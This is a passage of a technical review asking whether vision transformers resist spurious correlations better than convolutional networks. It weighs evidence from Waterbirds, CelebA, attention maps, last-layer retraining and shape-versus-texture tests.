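Ghosal and Li conclude that strong pretrained features are not enough for robustness. But a linear probe can score badly because of poor features or poor last-layer weights, and DFR is meant to separate these two causes. The probe learns its weights from data in which the background predicts the label 95% of the time, so it can give the background too much weight even if the features describe the birds well.

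Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*, also trained linear classifiers on frozen networks, and their best reached a WGA of 90.1%. Their classifiers learned from the same 4,795 biased images as Ghosal and Li's, so those images can't explain the difference between 68.3% and 90.1%. The frozen networks are the most obvious explanation. Mehta and colleagues used networks pretrained on either ImageNet or SWAG, a much larger collection in which the labels are hashtags. Some of the SWAG networks had further training on ImageNet. The table gives the best network of each type. RegNetY is a convolutional family.

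| Pretraining | Best convolutional network | WGA | Best transformer | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 69.7 | ViT-L/16 | 66.7 |
| SWAG | RegNetY-128GF | 84.4 | ViT-H/14 | 82.1 |
| SWAG, then ImageNet | RegNetY-128GF | 87.4 | ViT-H/14 | 90.1 |

With ImageNet pretraining, all the frozen networks of Mehta and colleagues score between 57.8% and 69.7%, the same range as the larger networks of Ghosal and Li, so the two studies agree where their networks are similar. The high scores appear only with SWAG, and mostly in very large networks. ViT-B/16, the size that Ghosal and Li tested, rises from 65.3% with ImageNet to 77.8% with SWAG followed by ImageNet, and the much larger ViT-H/14 reaches 90.1%.

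Mehta and colleagues' scores do not establish their conclusion that large transformers do better than large convolutional networks. The convolutional network leads in two of the three rows. All three gaps are three points or less, which could arise by chance from the choice of test images alone.

The effect of the data used for the last layer is clearest for the ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, which two teams tested frozen:

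| Last layer fitted on | WGA on Waterbirds |
|---|---|
| Biased training set (Mehta and colleagues) | 69.7 |
| Balanced validation images (Izmailov and colleagues) | 88.2 |

Both teams took the network from the torchvision library, and neither trained it on Waterbirds. The 18.5-point difference comes mostly from the last layer, although the teams also used different penalties and tuning. So the low scores of ordinary linear probes do not show that pretrained features lack information about birds. Ghosal and Li's experiment supports the narrower claim that pretrained features do not protect a classifier that learns its weights from biased data. The results for ViT-H/14 suggest that this claim has exceptions when the network is large enough and was trained on enough images.

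The very low score of the small transformers remains unexplained. The ViT-S/16 probe gets only 39.3% of the worst group right in training (22 of the 56 waterbirds on land, if they are the worst group), while the BiT R50x1 probe gets 98%. Part of the reason may be that ViT-S/16 gives the linear classifier 384 features per image and BiT R50x1 gives it 2,048, since a classifier with more inputs can fit rare exceptions more easily. But this cannot be the whole reason, because a frozen ResNet-18 with 512 features reached 61.2% in the experiments of Mehta and colleagues, who tried nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each network and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy. Ghosal and Li's implementation notes give settings for fine-tuning but not for the probes, so their ViT probes may have needed more training.

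It is also unclear why ViT-B/16 leads. Its probe and BiT R50x3's have the same test WGA, 68.3%, and the 8.8-point gap appears only after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could have given the transformer better bird features or a better-weighted last layer. Applying DFR to both networks before and after fine-tuning would distinguish these possibilities, but neither Ghosal and Li nor Mehta and colleagues fitted a balanced last layer.

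It is unclear why ViT-H/14 does well on biased data. Its size, the hashtag images and the extra training on ImageNet all seem to help, but Mehta and colleagues did not test a network of that size pretrained on ImageNet alone.

### Changing a single weight

A more recent method, from *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), changes even less of the network than DFR does. It edits only one last-layer weight per class in a trained classifier.

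To find the weight, they make a copy of the network, freeze everything but its last layer, and train that layer to recognise the spurious feature, for example to tell water from land. They then score each connection in the copy's last layer by how strongly it responds to the spurious feature and how much the loss depends on it. The connection with the highest score marks the weight to change in the original network. If w is the list of weights for a class and wⱼ the chosen one, its replacement is

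w′ⱼ = −(‖w‖² − wⱼ² + 1) / wⱼ

where ‖w‖² is the sum of all the squared weights. This makes the new decision boundary perpendicular to the old one. For a class with weights 2, 1 and 1, replacing the 2 gives −(6 − 4 + 1)/2 = −1.5. The full change is usually too strong, so they move only a fraction r of the way from the old weight to the new one. With r = 0.13, their choice for Waterbirds, the weight in the example would become 0.13 × (−1.5) + 0.87 × 2 = 1.545.

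On a ResNet-50, the edit raised WGA from 75.3% to 93.2% on Waterbirds and from 48.8% to 84.9% on blond-hair CelebA. This equals DFR on Waterbirds and is about three points lower on CelebA. The method needs labels for the spurious feature to train the copy, although Hakemi and colleagues describe it as free of group labels. Their rule for choosing r also compares group accuracies, which requires some images with known groups.

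They expect the method to work largely regardless of architecture, because it changes only the last layer. A ViT also ends in a linear layer, so the same formula applies. Changing one weight can remove the background's influence if a single feature carries most of the background information. If many features share that information, the edit will leave some of the influence in place, and if the same feature also describes the bird, the edit will harm the recognition of birds. Hakemi and colleagues had this problem with a classifier of handwritten digits. They could not fully remove the digit 3, probably because it shares most of its features with the 8.

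## Whether self-attention directs the model to the object

The pretraining images, the training recipe and the last layer can each change worst-group accuracy by as much as the reported gap between transformers and convolutional networks. Self-attention may still have an effect of its own, and Ghosal, Ming and Li proposed in their preprint that it is a source of the transformers' robustness.

They argue from the fact that the weights in global self-attention depend on what the patches show. If fine-tuning teaches the network to put most of the weight on the bird, all the vectors, including the class token, will mostly carry information about the bird, and the background will have less influence on the prediction. A convolutional filter cannot select the bird in this way because its weights are fixed.

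The same property supports the opposite prediction. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, expect attention to increase reliance on spurious features because it can link signals from distant parts of an image. Only experiments can show which effect is stronger.

### Attention rollout

The attention matrix of a single layer is hard to interpret, because after the first layer each patch's vector already contains information from other patches. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020 for language models, follows the information through all the layers by multiplying their attention matrices. For a ViT-B/16, which has 12 layers, this gives

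R = A₁₂ × A₁₁ × … × A₁

Row i of R estimates how much each original patch contributes to the final vector of patch i. The table shows the calculation for two layers and three patches, with made-up weights. Each cell lists the weights on the bill, the foot and the forest, in that order.

| Patch | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.60, 0.29, 0.11 |
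| Foot | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.40, 0.49, 0.11 |
| Forest | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.56, 0.33, 0.11 |

The forest's rollout weight on the bill is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.56. More than half of the forest patch's final vector therefore comes from the bill.

Ghosal, Ming and Li computed attention rollout for a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on Waterbirds. For each of the 576 patches in an image, they marked the one, five or ten patches with the highest rollout weights. The marks clustered on the bird's bill, claws and plumage, wherever the attending patch was. This happened even for a waterbird on land, where a network that relied on the background should have given the trees the most weight. In ColorMNIST, the marks likewise clustered on the digits.

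These pictures are weaker evidence than they look, because part of the agreement between patches comes from the matrix multiplication. Each row of the product is a weighted average of the rows of the earlier matrix, so the rows become more alike with every layer. In the example, the weights on the bill range from 0.3 to 0.7 after one layer and from 0.40 to 0.60 after two. After 12 layers, most patches will tend to give the most weight to the same patches, whether those show the bird or the forest. The location of those patches is the informative part of the result.

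Rollout also uses the attention weights but leaves out the values they multiply, the small network that processes each patch after every attention layer, and the last layer. A patch with a high weight may therefore add evidence for either class or hardly any evidence. The marked patches also come from a matrix that excludes the class token, although the prediction depends on that token's final state. Ghosal, Ming and Li show selected images and do not report how often the pattern holds across the test set.

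### The same maps from other networks

In the journal version, Ghosal and Li applied the method to ViT-Ti/16, a smaller model with the same architecture and pretraining images. Its patches attended to the bird in images from the majority groups, but attended most to the background in images from the minority groups, such as waterbirds on land. They conclude that a model's robustness correlates with the patches it attends to.

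That correlation is plausible, but it doesn't show that attention is the cause. Both networks use global self-attention, and in one of them it attends to the trees. The queries and keys that determine the attention weights are learned, as are the features and the last layer. If a network learns to recognise birds well, both its attention maps and its WGA will probably reflect this. An attention map therefore indicates what a transformer has learned, but not whether a convolutional network would have learned less from the same data.

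Ghosal and Li also made maps for a convolutional network, BiT R50x1 pretrained on ImageNet-1k. They used GradCAM, which highlights the image regions that contribute most to a class's score. The maps resemble those of ViT-Ti/16, highlighting the bird in majority images and the background in a minority image. The two weaker networks thus show the same failure, although only ViT-Ti/16 uses self-attention. Ghosal and Li did not publish a map for a convolutional network with a high WGA, so their maps cannot show whether such a network would also focus on the bird.

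Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) give a partial answer in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*. They mapped the regions behind each prediction on ImageNet photographs and measured how well the maps matched the object's outline. Their score, the area shared by the map and the outline divided by the area covered by either, was 62.6% for ConvNeXt-V2, a convolutional network, and between 60.4% and 62.9% for three transformers. ConvNeXt-V2 scored higher than all three on two other measures of the match. The maps are not strictly comparable, because the method uses attention weights for the transformers and activation sizes for ConvNeXt-V2. Even so, there is no sign in these results that a network needs self-attention to base its predictions on the object.

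Attention to a spurious feature does not prove that the feature affects the prediction. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines transformers that diagnose chest X-rays and identifies one attention head that places 34.6% of its attention on patches with annotations, marks on the image that are not part of the patient's body. Painting over the annotations lowered the head's attention to the corners of the image in 158 of 200 cases, so the head responds to the annotations. But switching the head off changed the predictions no more for images with annotations than for normal ones (p = 0.435). Other heads may carry the same information, in which case removing one head cannot show whether the network relies on it.

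### Limiting attention at test time

Ghosal, Ming and Li also tested global attention more directly in the preprint. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 in the usual way on Waterbirds and on grey-hair CelebA. Then, at test time only, they applied a mask that let each patch attend only to patches within a certain distance. The class token could still attend to every patch.

WGA and consistency fell steadily on both datasets as the permitted distance shrank. At a distance of 2, the network misclassified every test image in the smallest group. The three authors concluded that global attention is crucial to the robustness of ViT models.

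The obvious objection is that the network was never trained with the mask. Fine-tuning adjusted every layer to vectors produced by global attention. Under the mask, the softmax distributes the full weight over the few remaining patches, and each layer passes unfamiliar vectors to the next. This alone could lower accuracy, and accuracy on the rare group is likely to fall first because that group is the hardest to classify.

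The mask probably also harms the core feature more than the spurious one. A single patch can be enough to recognise leaves or water, and the class token can still collect this information from the whole image, whereas recognising a bird by its shape requires several patches, some of them far apart. The experiment therefore shows that this trained network needs its long-range connections to recognise birds in unusual places, but not that a network trained without them would rely more on backgrounds.

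A network trained with the mask could learn to work around it. If the mask's distance limit is measured in patches, information can move two patches per layer, or 24 patches in 12 layers, which is the full width of the image. Convolutional networks also spread information gradually across layers. A fairer experiment would apply the mask during pretraining and fine-tuning as well. A second control would remove the same number of connections at random, to test whether the length of the removed connections matters or only their number.

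Ghosal and Li leave the masked-attention experiment out of the journal version without giving a reason. In the conclusion, they still say that self-attention guides the model to the locations that matter for the label, but they no longer mention global attention.

Swin attends only within small windows, so it is close to a network trained with a mask. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, Swin-Base still comes within two points of ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds, although the recipes differ and Swin-Base does much worse with ImageNet-1k pretraining. A transformer therefore does not need global attention to reach a high WGA.

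### Removing patches, heads and features

Several later studies remove parts of the input or of the network to find where a transformer encodes spurious features. This method gives better evidence than an attention map because it measures the effect on the prediction.

Kang and colleagues removed each of the 196 patches of an image in turn from the input of a ViT-B/16 and recorded how much the model's confidence in the correct class dropped. They divided the largest drop for a patch outside the object's bounding box by the largest drop for a patch inside it. If the largest drop is 0.20 for a patch of the bird and 0.10 for a patch of the lake, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box.

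They compared three networks with the same architecture, one trained with labels and two trained with the self-supervised methods DINO and MAE (which learns to reconstruct hidden patches). On 26,317 ImageNet images that all three classified correctly, the average ratio was 0.64 for the network trained with labels, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. On images that at least one of them misclassified, the ratios ranged only from 0.83 to 0.94. So for the correctly classified images, the training method changes the influence of the surroundings by almost a factor of two, while the attention mechanism stays the same.

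Removing patches one at a time probably makes the ratio understate a network's reliance on backgrounds like those in Waterbirds. If a lake fills a hundred patches, the other 99 still show water after one is gone. High ratios can also have harmless causes, such as a bounding box that covers only part of the object. Kang and colleagues tested only transformers. Their method deletes patches from the input sequence, and a convolutional network needs a complete grid.

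Other studies remove attention heads and measure WGA directly. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) does this for CLIP's ViT, whose final class token is the sum of the outputs of all its heads and other components. CLIP classifies an image by comparing this token with the vectors of short texts, so each class's score includes a separate contribution from each head. Suppose that, for a waterbird in a forest, three heads contribute +0.3, −0.5 and +0.1 to the score for "waterbird" relative to "landbird". The total is −0.1, so the model predicts "landbird". If the second head responds to the forest, replacing its contribution with its average over the dataset, say −0.1, raises the total to +0.3 and corrects the prediction.

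To find such heads, they compare minority-group images that the model misclassifies with those it classifies correctly. Heads that matter more for the misclassified images probably encode the background. They replace the output of these heads with its average, and strengthen the heads that encode the bird using text descriptions from a language model. They report a gain in WGA of more than 50% over earlier methods that also need no training, on benchmarks that include Waterbirds. Changing only the most important head gave a significant improvement.

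*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) reports a similar result for other vision transformers. For each model, it selects the ten components most associated with location but not with birds, and replaces their outputs with their averages over Waterbirds. WGA and average group accuracy rose for every model. The test uses a new version of Waterbirds without the background photographs that happened to contain birds, so the scores are not directly comparable with those on the standard version.

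Both methods work because some components of a transformer specialise in the background, so self-attention can carry the spurious feature as well as the core feature to the class token. The two studies cover only transformers, and Yeo and colleagues chose the ViT because its output splits into separate parts. But the last layer of a convolutional network is also a sum of separate contributions, and Hakemi and colleagues raised the WGA of a ResNet-50 by almost 18 points by changing one weight per class. The background can therefore also be removed in models without attention.

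*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) analyzes three vision transformers at a finer level than attention heads. It trains sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a layer's output into features people can interpret, on every layer. For the ImageNet class "freight car", for example, a ViT combines features for containers, wheels and graffiti. Graffiti is a spurious feature because it is common on freight cars but does not define them.

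The study then removes spurious features of this kind and tests how well the ViT distinguishes images that show only the spurious feature from images of the class itself. Removing them raised the score from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and lowered ordinary accuracy only from 84.9% to 84.8%. The study has no convolutional control and does not report WGA. Its method follows features from one layer's output to the next and skips the attention layers, so it shows where a transformer holds a spurious feature but does not explain what attention contributes to it.

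Removing the background from the image itself has mixed effects. Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, divide each image into clusters of patches, black out all but the cluster they take to be the object, and drop half of the patches. With a large CLIP transformer, worst-group accuracy rose by 25.6% on Waterbirds and 82.5% on UrbanCars, a dataset of cars in urban and other settings. It fell by 39.7% on MetaShift and 70.0% on ImageNet-9, which tests ImageNet objects on swapped backgrounds. These are relative changes, not percentage points.

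They explain the gains by saying that, in CLIP, background patches match a text such as "a photo of a bird" better than the bird's own patches do. Their procedure builds in much of this result, because on datasets where they expect the background to be the spurious feature, they define the object as the cluster that matches the text least. The gains in WGA are better evidence, because they come from the model's predictions.

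One of their baselines bears more directly on attention. It keeps only the half of the patches that receive the most attention in an intermediate layer. If high attention reliably marked the object, this should remove much of the background and raise WGA. Over eight datasets, WGA rose by an average of only 2.3%, with gains on three and losses on two. The average could hide a larger effect on one dataset, and half of the patches can still include a lot of background when the object is a small bird. All the models in the study are transformers.

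### Steering with a convolutional control

Elisha and colleagues tested whether steering a network towards the object during fine-tuning helps a convolutional network as much as a transformer, which removing parts of a transformer can't show. In their method, a language model lists visible characteristics of each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird, and a segmentation model locates them in the images. Fine-tuning then rewards the network when these regions account for its prediction and penalises it when other regions do. A second loss term keeps the predictions close to the original ones. They used three ImageNet images for each of 500 classes.

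The table shows percent accuracy on the 500 classes not used for fine-tuning. ObjectNet contains photographs of objects with unusual backgrounds, poses and viewpoints.

| Model | Type | ImageNet-A, before | ImageNet-A, after | ObjectNet, before | ObjectNet, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Transformer | 17.2 | 25.4 | 34.3 | 41.0 |
| DINOv2 | Transformer | 21.4 | 29.1 | 41.4 | 47.2 |
| DeiT-III | Transformer | 21.0 | 28.6 | 40.9 | 47.7 |
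| ConvNeXt-V2 | Convolutional | 22.7 | 31.0 | 42.6 | 49.2 |

ConvNeXt-V2 gains 8.4 points on ImageNet-A and 6.6 on ObjectNet, compared with 7.7 to 8.2 and 5.9 to 6.9 for the transformers. These small differences between models are not meaningful, since Elisha and colleagues' own scores for the fine-tuned ViT-B on ImageNet-A range from 24.1% to 27.8% across their experiments. The method helps both kinds of network by a similar amount, although they developed it mainly for transformers. They did not test it on Waterbirds or measure WGA, and both test sets contain other difficulties besides misleading backgrounds.

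An earlier study, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023), includes a convolutional control. It fine-tunes CLIP on Waterbirds with an additional loss that uses language to describe the spurious feature. Among the methods compared, this one had the best worst-group accuracy with a ResNet-50 and the second-best with a ViT. Steering through language therefore doesn't depend on self-attention in the image network, although the pretrained model must be able to connect the words with what is in the image.

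### An experiment that would isolate attention

To measure the effect of self-attention itself, researchers would have to train networks that differ only in how they mix information between patches. Depth, width, patch size, pretraining images and the training recipe would all stay the same. Self-attention differs from convolution in two ways, so the experiment needs four networks to separate the effects of the two differences.

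| Reach of each layer | Weights depend on the image | Weights fixed after training |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Global self-attention | One learned weight for each pair of positions |
| Neighbouring patches | Self-attention in windows | Convolution |

If long reach protects against spurious features, both networks in the top row should have a higher WGA than those in the bottom row. If selecting patches by their content matters, both networks with self-attention should have a higher WGA than the other two, whatever their reach. If neither matters, all four should score about the same.

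The comparison would also need small and large pretraining sets, and several recipes and pretraining runs for each network. Measuring WGA before and after DFR would show whether attention changes the features or only their weights in the prediction.

Swin Base and ConvNeXt Base nearly match the bottom row of the table, but they differ in their training recipes and in more than the mixing step. Stojnić and colleagues trained their ResNet-50, ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny more alike, but they measured sensitivity to camera traces and did not report WGA. Fine-tuning those three networks on Waterbirds would take little compute compared with pretraining them, and would remove the differences in pretraining data and optimiser settings that affect comparisons between published models.

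## Background, texture and simplicity tests

Until someone runs such an experiment, tests with other spurious features provide indirect evidence. Pinto and colleagues ran three such tests on 13 networks: six BiT, three ConvNeXt, two ViT and two Swin. All were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then trained further on ImageNet-1k, with each family keeping its own training recipe.

### A digit next to a picture

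The first test comes from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). Each image has two halves, a handwritten digit from MNIST and a small photograph from CIFAR-10. Pinto and colleagues use a version with two classes. For example, a 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half is enough to predict the label.

At test time, researchers scramble either the digit or the picture in each image and leave the other intact. A network that uses only the digit will still be right when the picture is scrambled, but its accuracy will fall to about 50% when the digit is scrambled. A network that uses both will lose some accuracy in each case. Researchers call the preference for the easier of two predictive features simplicity bias. The 2020 study found an extreme form of this bias in four convolutional networks, including a ResNet-50. All four relied only on the digit,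 whichever pairs of classes the study used.

Pinto and colleagues fine-tuned each of the 13 networks on such images for three passes. All of them then classified every ordinary test image correctly. The table shows their percentage accuracy on the scrambled images.

| Networks | Digit scrambled | Picture scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| BiT (six sizes) | 48.1 to 48.5 | 99.9 to 100 |
| ConvNeXt (three sizes) | 48.2 to 48.8 | 99.7 to 99.9 |
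| Swin (two sizes) | 48.7 to 48.8 | 99.6 to 99.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 48.6 | 99.8 |
| ViT-L/16 | 52.8 | 95.7 |

Twelve of the networks make almost no use of the picture. Their scores with a scrambled digit are all close to 48.4%, probably because the random digit matched the picture in that share of the test images.

ViT-L/16 is a partial exception. Both of its scores are consistent with a network that classifies about 9% of the images by the picture and the rest by the digit. Size alone cannot explain this, since the largest BiT has three times as many parameters and shows no such effect. Global self-attention cannot explain it either, because ViT-B/16 also uses it. Pinto and colleagues offer no explanation and report a single score per network, so the difference may not appear in a second fine-tuning run.

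Three passes is a short schedule, but longer training may not help. In the experiment with all ten digits and ten kinds of picture in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024), accuracy on images outside the training pattern did not rise late in training.

Pinto and colleagues also mapped the attention of ViT-B/16 and blacked out the pixels that received the least. Most of what remained was the digit. Attention had no particular focus in the first layer and concentrated around the digit in later ones. This fits the view that attention maps reflect what a network has learned. Self-attention could have combined the two halves from the first layer on, but a network can reach zero training error using only the digit, so also using the picture would barely lower the loss.

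The test measures only predictions, so the networks may still have features that describe the picture. The ResNet-50 that Kirichenko and colleagues trained without counterexamples, for instance, could still recognise birds on plain grey. But the 2024 study found some evidence that a strong simplicity bias can also make complex features harder to learn. Refitting the last layer on images with scrambled digits would show whether the 13 networks learned features that describe the picture.

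### Objects on swapped backgrounds

The second test uses ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs with versions in which the object has a new background. In the "mixed-same" version the background comes from another image of the same class, and in the "mixed-random" version it comes from an image of a different class. Both versions contain the same kind of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them mainly measures how much a misleading background hurts:

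background gap = accuracy (mixed-same) − accuracy (mixed-random)

If a network gets 90% with a same-class background and 85% with a random one, its gap is 5 points. The table gives results in percent, and Pinto and colleagues calculated the gaps before rounding.

| Model | Original | Mixed-same | Mixed-random | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 98.0 | 94.0 | 90.4 | 3.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 97.4 | 92.4 | 88.0 | 4.3 |
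| Swin-B | 97.8 | 90.9 | 86.5 | 4.5 |
| BiT R50x3 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 80.2 | 4.9 |
| BiT R50x1 | 94.6 | 83.2 | 76.2 | 7.0 |

ConvNeXt has the smallest gap, although it is purely convolutional, and its largest version has a gap of 2.9 points. The gaps of the six BiT networks range from 4.5 to 7.0 points and overlap with those of Swin. The two convolutional families therefore differ from each other at least as much as ConvNeXt differs from the transformers. Pinto and colleagues conclude that self-attention may not be the only reason small ResNets do worse than transformers.

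BiT R50x3 loses 10.0 points when the object is pasted onto another background of its own class and only 4.9 more when the class of the background changes, so most of its loss occurs before the background becomes misleading. Part of the first loss may come from the pasting. Using the same resizing and cropping for every model, which held BiT back on ImageNet-A, may also affect these results, but Pinto and colleagues did not repeat the background test with each model's recommended resizing and cropping.

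### Objects with the wrong texture

For the third test, Pinto and colleagues used cue-conflict images, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2019 to find out whether networks classify by shape or by texture. Style transfer gives an object of one class the surface of another, for example a cat with the skin of an elephant. A network that classifies this image as a cat has used the shape, so higher accuracy on the shape label means that texture misleads the network less.

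ViT-L/16 scores 47.2%, far ahead of the best BiT (37.2%), the best ConvNeXt (37.0%) and the best Swin (30.1%). At the Base size, Swin-B scores 27.0%, behind ViT-B/16 (30.8%) and ConvNeXt-B (30.6%), which are nearly level, differing by two of the set's 1,280 images. The smallest BiT scores 31.1%, slightly more than either of those Base models.

The ranking of families therefore depends on the test. When the best network of each family is compared, ConvNeXt leads on backgrounds, followed by ViT, with Swin and BiT almost tied for last. On textures, ViT leads, BiT and ConvNeXt are level, and Swin is last. The families barely differ on the digit test. Pinto and colleagues conclude that transformers can be about as prone to these biases as convolutional networks, and that self-attention alone might not be enough to avoid them.

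### Problems with the cue-conflict score

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) question the cue-conflict images. They point out that style transfer does not cleanly separate shape from texture, because outlines from the texture image can remain visible, and that one cue often overwhelms the other. Human participants in their study identified the shape in 78% of the images but the texture in only 42%.

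They also criticise the usual score, which is a ratio:

shape bias = correct shape answers / (correct shape answers + correct texture answers)

A network that gets the shape right on 8% of images and the texture right on 2% has a shape bias of 0.8. A network that scores 80% and 20% has the same shape bias, although it recognises far more of both. Shape bias can also rise while shape recognition falls. One ResNet-50 trained to withstand small deliberate changes to the pixels has a shape bias of 0.74, against 0.22 for an ordinary ResNet-50, but it recognises shapes less well on clean outlines.

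Another problem is that the standard procedure ignores a network's output outside 16 broad classes. This restriction raises the average shape accuracy of convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1k from 4% to 20%. Pinto and colleagues report accuracy on the shape label, so the problem with the ratio does not affect their scores. The mixed cues do affect them, and the class restriction probably does too, since their scores are much higher than 4%.

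Newer studies measure each cue separately. Kim and colleagues use white outlines on black to test shape and rearranged patches from inside the object to test texture. For each image, they find the position r of the correct label in the network's ranking of all classes, then average 1/r over the images. They call this average sensitivity. It is 1 if the correct label always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

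Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, remove one cue at a time from 800 photographs and measure how much of its accuracy a network keeps. They cut each image into a grid and shuffle the pieces to disrupt shape, smooth the surfaces to remove texture, and convert the image to greyscale to remove colour. A ResNet-50 trained with a basic recipe keeps 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% after a shuffle on a 6 × 6 grid, so it relies mostly on local shape. Humans keep 98% without texture and 76% after the shuffle.

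### Network family and training

The two studies also show how much of the apparent difference between model families comes from training. Both tested ResNet-50 trained with a basic recipe and with modern recipes that use strong augmentation, taken from the same earlier work.

| Network | Shape sensitivity (Kim and colleagues) | Accuracy kept after shuffling (Burgert and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
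| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 0.56 | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 0.75 to 0.85 (eight recipes) | 62% (one recipe) |
| ViT-B | 0.72 | 64% |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 71% |

Changing the training recipe brings ResNet-50 to the level of ViT-B in both studies. Burgert and colleagues conclude that this challenges the idea that transformers are inherently more shape-oriented than convolutional networks. Kim and colleagues avoid comparing architecture families in their main analysis because the transformers were trained with stronger augmentation than most of the convolutional networks.

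Architecture still has some effect. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, Swin and DeiT keep 71% and 73% of their accuracy after shuffling, compared with 65% for the best convolutional network, ConvNeXt-V2. However, these two transformers have about three times as many parameters as it does. Some augmentations, such as blanking out parts of an image, also resemble shuffling and may have prepared the networks for it.

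Among convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues compared using the same basic recipe, shape sensitivity rises with the receptive field, the area of the image that can influence one output (rank correlation 0.94). BagNet-33, whose features each cover only 33 × 33 pixels, has a shape sensitivity of 0.24, compared with 0.56 for ResNet-50. A larger receptive field therefore seems to help a network use shape, but other factors also matter, because ViT-B, which has global attention in every layer, scores lower than Swin-B, which attends within windows.

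The largest comparison of pretraining comes from Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*. They make two versions of each of 1,200 ImageNet photographs. One keeps the outlines and smooths away the texture. The other divides the image into 32 irregular cells and fills each with a random piece of the same photograph, which keeps the texture and destroys the shape. If S and T are a network's accuracies on the two versions, and s and t are the averages of these accuracies over all 43 networks in the study, then

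shape bias = (S/s) / (S/s + T/t)

A value above 0.5 means the network does relatively better with shape than the average network. This measure ranks the 43 networks in nearly the same order as the cue-conflict score, with a rank correlation of 0.905. But the two measures give different results for the effect of pretraining, as the table shows.

| Network | Type | Pretraining | Accuracy without texture | Shape bias, cue decomposition | Shape bias, cue conflict |
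|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | ImageNet | 24.3% | 0.300 | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | CLIP | 55.7% | 0.534 | 0.207 |
| RegNetY | Convolutional | SWAG, then ImageNet | 79.7% | 0.546 | 0.456 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | CLIP, then ImageNet | 83.8% | 0.563 | 0.348 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | ImageNet | 68.3% | 0.527 | 0.321 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | ImageNet | 69.9% | 0.528 | 0.455 |
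| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | CLIP | 83.1% | 0.582 | 0.471 |

When shape bias is measured with cue decomposition, switching ResNet-50 from ImageNet to CLIP pretraining raises it by 0.23, as much as replacing the network with a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet. When both networks are pretrained with CLIP, the transformer's shape bias is only 0.05 higher. The convolutional networks with very large pretraining sets also have slightly higher shape bias than the transformers pretrained on ImageNet.

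Architecture family matters more on the cue-conflict score. CLIP pretraining raises ResNet-50's score by only 0.04, and the CLIP transformer scores 0.26 above it. Even the largest CLIP ResNet reaches only 0.366, well below every CLIP transformer in the study. This is the clearest sign of a difference between families in these tests, but it comes from the measure with the most known faults. RegNetY is also an exception, scoring the same as ViT-B/16.

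Overall, pretraining and training recipe predict these results better than whether a network is convolutional or a transformer. Heinert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks lean towards texture and transformers are almost balanced, but this fits mainly because most of their convolutional networks are older ResNets and VGGs pretrained on ImageNet. They also list two Inception networks, which are convolutional, among the transformers. Their study does not separate the effects of data and recipe. The CLIP networks also classify by matching images to text, while the others use a last layer trained on ImageNet.

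### Relevance to Waterbirds and CelebA

The background and texture tests evaluate networks trained on ImageNet without further training on a biased dataset, so any reliance on the spurious feature comes from ImageNet. In Waterbirds, the fine-tuning data links birds to backgrounds, so a network that relies little on backgrounds in ImageNet can still learn to rely on them.

The published scores fit this. The table compares the results of Pinto and colleagues with the Waterbirds scores that Ghosal and Li measured for the same architectures with ImageNet-21k pretraining.

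| Model | Background gap (lower is better) | Shape accuracy, cue-conflict images | WGA on Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 4.3 | 30.8 | 89.3 |
| Swin-B | 4.5 | 27.0 | 87.5 |
| BiT R50x3 | 4.9 | 33.1 | 80.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 3.5 | 30.6 | 76.7 |
| BiT R50x1 | 7.0 | 31.1 | 75.1 |

ConvNeXt-B has the smallest background gap but the second-lowest WGA. Swin-B is the most easily misled by texture but has the second-highest WGA. Five networks are too few to measure a correlation, and the networks Pinto and colleagues tested had further training on ImageNet-1k. Still, neither test would have predicted Swin's lead of almost 11 points over ConvNeXt on Waterbirds.

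The digit test is closer to Waterbirds in that the network learns the spurious link during fine-tuning, but it has no counterexamples, while Waterbirds has 240. Ghosal, Ming and Li attribute ViT's advantage to better generalisation from such rare images. If they are right, the advantage should disappear without counterexamples, and in the digit test ViT-B/16 is no better than the BiT networks.

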